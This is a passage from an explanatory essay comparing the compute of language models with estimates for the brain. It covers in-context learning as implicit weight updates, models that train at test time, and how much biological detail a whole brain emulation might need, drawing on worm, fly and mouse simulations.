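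This equivalence is exact, but the patch depends on the token that the model is processing. In the example, the patch has no effect on a token for which $a$ is $(0, 1)$, although the prompt probably would affect it. Each token therefore needs its own patch, while ordinary training produces one change that applies to all later inputs. Dherin and co-authors approximated the separate patches with a single one, but tested this only in a one-layer transformer on regression problems.

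The equivalence also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing useful. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error. Their better evidence for learning is that, on regression problems, the patches resembled the changes that real training made to the same weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the analogy between in-context learning and gradient descent holds for real language models. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but in-context learning depends on the order. They confirmed this dependence in LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, using eight examples in ten different orders. They also calculated that von Oswald's construction would require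 over 99.99% of the entries in LLaMa's key and query matrices to be zero, and found that far fewer were close to zero.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) points out another difference. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, whereas gradient descent adjusts a layer using the error at the output. These objections count against the claim that prompts work by gradient descent, but not against Dherin's equation, which shows only that some change to the weights would have had the same effect as the prompt.

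None of this adds any FLOP to a compute comparison, because the hardware never calculates the patch and the forward pass already includes all the work that the prompt requires.

### Models that change their parameters in use

Some experimental models train part of themselves as they run. The delta rule is a simple case, since it is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert v - Wk\rVert^2$. In test-time training, the designer chooses an error, and an optimiser updates the memory to reduce it as the text arrives. The memory can then be a multi-layer network instead of one matrix.

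The extra computation depends mainly on how large the memory is. Suppose that each token requires a forward pass through the memory to find the error, a backward pass, a change to the weights, and another forward pass to read the result. On the counts given earlier, that takes 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 FLOP per memory weight, compared with 2 for a frozen weight. If a tenth of a model's weights belong to the memory, the average is

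$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8$$

A model that updates its memory's weights as it runs uses 40% more FLOP per weight than a frozen model. It is also harder to train. A simple implementation would have to store the memory's weights after every token, which can easily take more space than a GPU has, so practical designs recompute the weights or process tokens in chunks.

*Titans* (2025) combines a memory of this kind with attention over a limited stretch of recent text and a set of parameters that stay fixed after training. The memory's parameters change according to how surprising each input is. The paper tests the design on language, time series and DNA, and reports that it can handle contexts of more than two million tokens.

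*Titans Revisited* (2025) explains that these results were difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. It presents a new implementation, including a version without attention, to see how much the memory contributes. Linear attention models are much easier to check, since working code for most of them is public and several groups have built on one another's designs.

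*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own stream of information. On this view, training and running are not separate phases, because different parts of the model learn at different levels. The paper's example, HOPE, combines a network that modifies itself with memories that update at different rates, somewhat like the slow and fast variables in the Benna–Fusi synapse. The paper reports promising results in language modelling and continual learning, among other tasks.

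*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, describes a model more directly inspired by the brain. As the model reads, it stores short-term memory by strengthening connections between artificial neurons according to a Hebbian rule. The main results for this model and for HOPE come from their own developers.

A model that changes its own weights can also become unstable. Under the delta rule, each update multiplies the part of the memory along the key by $1 - \beta\lVert k\rVert^2$. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\lVert k\rVert^2$ is 3, this factor is −2, so ten repetitions would make an old memory about a thousand times as large. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts HOPE's approach to images, limits the size of each step and proves that its updates cannot grow in this way. It does not test HOPE's original results on language.

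*Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that current systems cannot accumulate knowledge from experience as people do, and that this may change sooner than expected if continual learning techniques scale. That is possible, but companies would still have the same reasons to freeze weights even if models had a larger memory that updated itself.

### Which figures to compare

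A brain and a deployed language model both change while they run, but they differ in how much changes and for how long. The linear transformer layer described above has about 400 slow weights for every fast one, and the fast weights normally disappear when the conversation ends. Most synapses in a brain can probably change, and some of the changes last for years.

Inference with frozen weights is therefore best compared with an estimate of the brain's compute that leaves out long-term learning. That estimate should still include short-term plasticity, because the AI model's compute already includes storing and searching its context. This choice can affect the brain's total more than the AI model's, since the Tsodyks–Markram model of short-term plasticity needs about 34 times as many FLOP per spike as a fixed weight.

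| Model's figure | Closest figure for a brain |
|---|---|
| Inference with frozen weights | signalling and short-term plasticity |
| Inference with test-time training | the same, plus learning at some of the synapses |
| Inference plus a share of regular retraining | signalling and all learning, averaged over time |
| The original training run | signalling and learning while growing up, and perhaps part of evolution |

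How much retraining adds to the compute per copy depends on how many copies are running. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, using $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP each time, and each running copy uses $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Spread over six months, the training averages about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. With a million copies running constantly, that adds about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s to each, or 20%. With 10,000 copies, it adds about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s to each, or 20 times what inference uses. Including retraining still matches learning in brains only loosely, because all the copies receive the same new knowledge, whereas each brain learns from its own experience.

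The last row of the table is the least certain. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing the training of slow weights with evolution, and the changes in fast weights with learning in a brain. What a person learns in a lifetime would then correspond to what a model does with its context, rather than to its training. This fits the general ability to learn from examples, which a model acquires in training and a baby partly inherits, but not facts such as the capital of Peru, which a model also stores in its slow weights but no child inherits. Training seems to correspond partly to evolution and partly to growing up, and nobody knows how to divide its FLOP between the two.

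## Must a brain emulation simulate finer detail because there is no divide?

The brain figures in these comparisons count spikes and changes at synapses, and leave out most of what happens inside a cell. Some people argue that it isn't safe to leave this detail out, because brains have nothing like an instruction set. On their view, a brain emulation (a simulation of a brain's mechanisms detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does) would have to follow ion channels, proteins or even single molecules. That could raise the FLOP/s required by a factor of ten million or far more.

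1. An instruction set guarantees that a simulation of a processor can ignore everything below the level of instructions.
2. Evolution gave brains no such guarantee.
3. Details at any lower level may therefore affect what a brain does.
4. A brain emulation must therefore simulate those details.

It is hard to deny that low-level details may matter. The weak point is the move from "may matter" to "must simulate".

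### What an instruction set lets an emulator ignore

Carlsmith's example, the old MOS 6502 processor, shows how much work the guarantee saves. A group of enthusiasts photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring, and wrote a simulator that tracks all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it for *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), but the simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games for long.

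An instruction-level emulator doesn't simulate transistors. It stores the contents of memory and of the chip's registers, which hold seven bytes in total, and looks up how each instruction changes them. In the Atari console that played these games, the chip's clock ticked about 1.2 million times per second. If a transistor simulator updates each of the chip's 3,510 transistors once per tick, it makes about 4 billion updates per second of play. A typical instruction takes about three ticks, so the instruction-level emulator carries out about 400,000 instructions in the same second of play. If each instruction takes 50 operations, that is 20 million operations, about 200 times fewer. Ordinary laptops run such emulators at full speed.

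The guarantee covers only what the designers specified. They assigned a meaning to 151 of the 256 possible instruction codes. The other codes also have effects, which depend on how the circuits are connected, and some programmers used them. A few give results that vary from chip to chip and with temperature. Brains evolved without a specification, so they may rely on many similar side effects. But emulator writers rarely need to simulate transistors to handle the unofficial codes, because they can find out what each code does and add it to the table.

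Jonas and Kording used the transistor simulator to test whether neuroscientists' standard methods could reveal how the chip works. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors prevented all three from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. Each of these does only a small job, such as part of an addition, that happened to be needed for that game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

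Other methods also failed to produce the textbook description, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical search for influences between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall. Another method picked out the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

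The chip has an unusually clean separation between instructions and transistors, and these methods did not find it, so neuroscientists' failure to find a clean level of description in the brain is weak evidence that there isn't one. The simulator required only a complete wiring diagram and the behaviour of one type of transistor, and nobody had to work out the chip's organisation from its activity. Brains have hundreds of types of neuron, and nobody has fully measured how their outputs depend on their inputs.

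### The cost of each level

The range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{43}$ FLOP/s mentioned earlier comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that followed a workshop in Oxford. They listed eleven levels of detail, and estimated the computation for most of them by multiplying the number of things to track, the FLOP for each update, and the updates per second. For the metabolic level, for example, this gives

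$$10^{18} \times 10^3 \times 10^4 = 10^{25} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | $10^8$ groups of neurons with $10^{13}$ connections | $10^2$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Spiking network | $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^{15}$ connections | $10^3$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Electrophysiology | $10^{16}$ voltages, ion concentrations and similar variables | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ |
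| Metabolism | $10^{18}$ concentrations of chemicals in small compartments | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Single molecules | $10^{25}$ molecules | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ |

These figures are very rough. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP per connection in the spiking network, which would make the total $10^{19}$, not the $10^{18}$ they give. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list, has enough arithmetic speed for $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. The electrophysiological model would take about 4,500 machines as fast as LineShine, and the metabolic model about 4.5 million.

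The population model needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's headline figure only by coincidence. The model has no individual neurons, whereas his main method counts every synapse. His figure is lower than the one for a spiking network largely because he counts operations only when a spike arrives, while Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection each millisecond. If each synapse received one spike per second, updating connections only when spikes arrive would reduce $10^{19}$ FLOP/s to $10^{16}$. This thousandfold reduction depends on how someone writes the program, not on how much biological detail it includes.

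In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally favoured a level of detail between a spiking network and a metabolic model. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes, which would take $10^{27}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, but that later ones could mostly do without this detail. Early emulations may need it because people first have to find out what they can leave out.

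### From "may matter" to "must simulate"

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have scale separation, meaning that a coarse description is enough to predict what a brain does. They don't assume that brains come with a specification that guarantees this. A laser has scale separation because physicists can predict how its beam develops from a few large-scale quantities, even though countless atoms are interacting with the light. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a detailed prediction has to include both. Neither atoms nor fluids come with a specification, so the lack of one in brains doesn't show whether a brain is more like the laser or the turbulent fluid.

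Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating a brain is infeasible if brains have no scale separation at any practical level. They also mention evidence that small causes can have large effects in brains. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This finding counts against a model that tracks only populations of neurons, but it doesn't show that anything smaller than a neuron needs to be modeled separately.

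Chaos does not necessarily mean that an emulation must simulate finer detail. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in its starting state eventually changes everything it does. No simulation could therefore predict a brain's exact behaviour for long. But noise already makes a brain's behaviour vary, and the person remains recognisably the same. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the brain could have done.

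A detail can affect behaviour without adding any work to the simulation. For example, a modeller could represent a drug's effect as a drop in the probability of neurotransmitter release. If someone has an enzyme variant that clears dopamine more slowly throughout life, a modeller can lower one clearance rate at the start and never simulate the enzyme. Finer simulation is necessary only when a detail keeps changing, affects behaviour, and can't be predicted from the variables already in the model.

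The argument for finer detail is more persuasive when it is about scanning. Current methods for mapping every synapse destroy the tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with AI assistance, points out that a team might scan a human brain, discover that it had failed to record an important molecule, and be unable to scan the brain again. This is a good reason to record more detail than the simulation is likely to use, but it does little to establish how many FLOP/s the simulation will need.

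### Complicated neurons and unfinished worms

The best-known case for more computation per neuron comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. In 2021 they trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a large neuron from the rat cortex would fire. They needed a network with between five and eight layers. Running one takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, so using one for each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons would take

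$$10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP/s},$$

two million times Carlsmith's headline figure.

This seriously challenges models that treat a neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs. But the experiment tested only whether certain networks were large enough, so a better-designed program might need far fewer operations. The networks also imitated a detailed computer model rather than a living cell. When the group removed the NMDA receptors from that model, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it. Much of the complexity therefore came from one well-known mechanism, which a modeller could include without simulating every protein in the cell.

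People who doubt coarse models often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers published the wiring diagram of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but nobody has produced a complete working emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the attempts, including OpenWorm, which began in 2011 and can simulate basic crawling. In the version the report describes, the simulated nervous system controls the body but receives no sensory feedback from it. Researchers have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's developers had to use values from other species.

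BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm simulation, connects brain, body and surroundings in both directions. It models 136 neurons, divides each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its designers had direct electrical recordings for only five representative neurons. They chose synapse strengths by searching for values that reproduced the activity seen in real worms.

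A lack of computing power can't explain why these models remain incomplete. Even at Beniaguev's $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s per neuron, 300 neurons would need only $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, about 6% of what a V100 can do. The models mostly lack data, some of which concern finer detail. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel between cells without a synapse. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, partly because of signalling outside synapses.

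A worm model that contains only synapses is probably inadequate, but adding neuropeptides could take little compute. If a model tracked the concentration of 300 neuropeptides around each of 300 neurons, it would have 90,000 extra variables. Updating each variable 100 times per second, at 10 FLOP per update, would add $9 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s. The hard part is finding out which cells release each molecule and what it does.

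### Reasons to expect that coarse models will work

One reason to think an emulation might not need finer detail is that signalling between cells is a bottleneck. Carlsmith argues that processes inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if they change the signals the neuron sends. At about 10 bits per spike, a neuron that fires once per second sends only about 10 bits per second through its spikes. Millions of proteins inside the cell can affect the rest of the brain only through those spikes or through slower chemical signals.

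The bottleneck limits the size of a neuron's output but not the work needed to compute it. A program that tests whether a large number is prime gives a one-bit answer but may need billions of operations to compute it. Processes inside the cell can also change how it responds a week later. The bottleneck makes it unlikely that the position of every protein matters, but it doesn't show that a neuron is simple.

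Robin Hanson argues more generally that a device that processes signals has to keep them separate from everything else going on inside it. A radio, for example, would be useless if it changed station whenever its case got warm. Hanson therefore expects cells to have evolved to shield their signals from most of their other physical properties. This is a good argument for some scale separation, even without a designer, but it is less helpful for deciding which properties carry the signals. A modeller who found that temperature made little difference might safely leave it out, but would still have to investigate neuropeptides.

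Simulations provide direct evidence that small circuits can work with different parameters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. The versions differed in the strength of their synapses and the numbers of various ion channels. Hundreds of thousands produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, including some whose parameters were very different from one another.

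This means that a simulation may not need exact parameter values to reproduce a behaviour. It doesn't show that a simulation can leave out ion channels, since every version of the model included them. Versions that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently under new ones. Marder's laboratory later heated the real circuit in crabs and found that rhythms that had looked similar at ordinary temperatures broke down in different ways. A model tested only under normal conditions could therefore have the wrong parameters without anyone noticing.

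Simulating some behaviours does not even seem to require modelling individual neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simZFish, a model of a young zebrafish in which each unit represents the average firing rate of many similar neurons. Real fish swim against a current to stay in place when they see their surroundings drift past. The simulated fish does the same, and so does a robot running the model in moving water. The model succeeds at something like Sandberg and Bostrom's population level, but it covers only this one reflex.

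### Tests with flies and mice

Complete wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's brain have made better tests possible. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons, connected by about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses it contains, whether they excite or inhibit, and one scaling factor shared by all connections. The group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons to predict which other neurons would respond and which could make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies agreed with most of the predictions.

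The model succeeded even though it has no neuropeptides, no learning and almost no differences between types of neuron. This suggests that wiring determines a great deal about how signals travel from the senses to a simple movement. Feeding and grooming are an easy test, however, because they depend on fairly direct pathways. The model also has no spontaneous activity, so it can't show how hunger or sleep changes the fly's behaviour.

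Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system. They built a model from the known wiring of 64 types of neuron, then trained it to detect motion in videos, letting the training set the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which the group hadn't used for training. In this case, knowing the wiring and the task was enough to recover much of the missing detail.

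Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks with identical connections. One network performed a task, and they trained the other to do the same task without giving it the properties of the first network's individual neurons. The second network often learned the task, but its activity was quite different. Training it to match recordings from a small number of the first network's neurons usually removed most of the difference. The number of recordings needed depended on how complex the overall activity was rather than on the number of neurons. A wiring diagram may therefore leave a lot undetermined, but measuring some of the neurons could supply the missing information without modelling all of them more finely.

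The largest simulations of mammalian brains have mainly tested what computers can do. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. This shows that a model at roughly the electrophysiological level is feasible for part of a small mammal's brain, but not that the model behaves like a mouse, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse cortex to build it from, and the simulation left out learning.

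Estimates for complete mammalian brains remain very uncertain even after modelers choose a level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 preprint puts a mouse brain at about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, modeling each neuron with one to five compartments. The summary on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives $5 \times 10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times as much. For a human brain it gives about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Carlsmith's headline figure.

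Much of the human figure could again depend on how the simulation is programmed. The LessWrong post attributes 98% of the computation in a similar estimate to synapses, which the simulation updates at every time step. By its calculation, updating them only when spikes arrive, along with other changes, would reduce the total to between $3 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, even with some learning added. The post argues that memory would then be the main limit.

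None of these tests has found a level of detail at which a whole animal's behaviour becomes predictable. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details are necessary, and they recommend settling the question in worms, fish and flies. These animals are small enough that researchers can build a very detailed model, then remove one kind of detail at a time to see when the model stops reproducing the animal's behaviour.

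### Matching a performance and copying a person

How much detail a simulation needs also depends on whether it must work the way a brain does or only match a brain's performance. A language model can write a good letter without simulating synapses. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators because they imitate what brains produce. In his terms, an emulation must also copy the structure that produces the behaviour.

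Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. Extra computation can't fix the imitation, because the diary contains far too little information to determine what is in the writer's synapses.

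Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish emulating a typical human brain from emulating a particular person's. An emulation of a typical brain has to behave and learn as people generally do. The results of Prinz and her colleagues are encouraging for this purpose, because many sets of parameters work and any of them will do. An emulation of a particular person has to keep most of that person's memories and skills, so it needs that person's own parameters. John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the workshop, thought this would require at least a spiking network and probably a metabolic model.

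Learning may be the hardest part to get right. According to the LessWrong post, people can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is robust. Long-term learning seems more delicate, since both benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and lack of sleep impair the formation of new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore seem normal for an hour and then gradually become a different person. Most current models avoid this problem only because their synapses never change.

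Even so, finer rules for learning wouldn't necessarily need much more computation. A protein that affects how a synapse changes over several hours doesn't need an update every millisecond. With $10^{15}$ synapses, 1,000 chemical variables at each, and 10 FLOP to update each variable once a minute, the extra work is

$$\frac{10^{15} \times 10^3 \times 10}{60} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

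This is far more than $10^{15}$ but less than 2% of the $10^{19}$ given on the project's website. Storing the variables would be harder. At one byte each, they would fill $10^{18}$ bytes, several hundred times the 1 to 3 petabytes the project estimates for a human brain.

People who use a single brain figure can easily overlook these different aims. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s as the compute needed to reproduce "brain-like competence in a brain-like way". At that figure, a computer with $10^{19}$ FLOP/s could run 10,000 digital minds. The same computer could run only one mind if that mind were a copy of a particular person, simulated at the level of detail assumed on the project's website.

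Flies could provide an early test of what it takes to copy an individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and they keep these preferences for days. Researchers could record a fly's preference, map its brain, and check whether a model built from the map turns the same way. If simple spiking models passed this test for many flies, the wiring would probably determine the preference. If the models passed only after researchers added the amounts of certain proteins at each synapse, scanners would have to record those proteins. The simulation might still need them only to set its starting weights.
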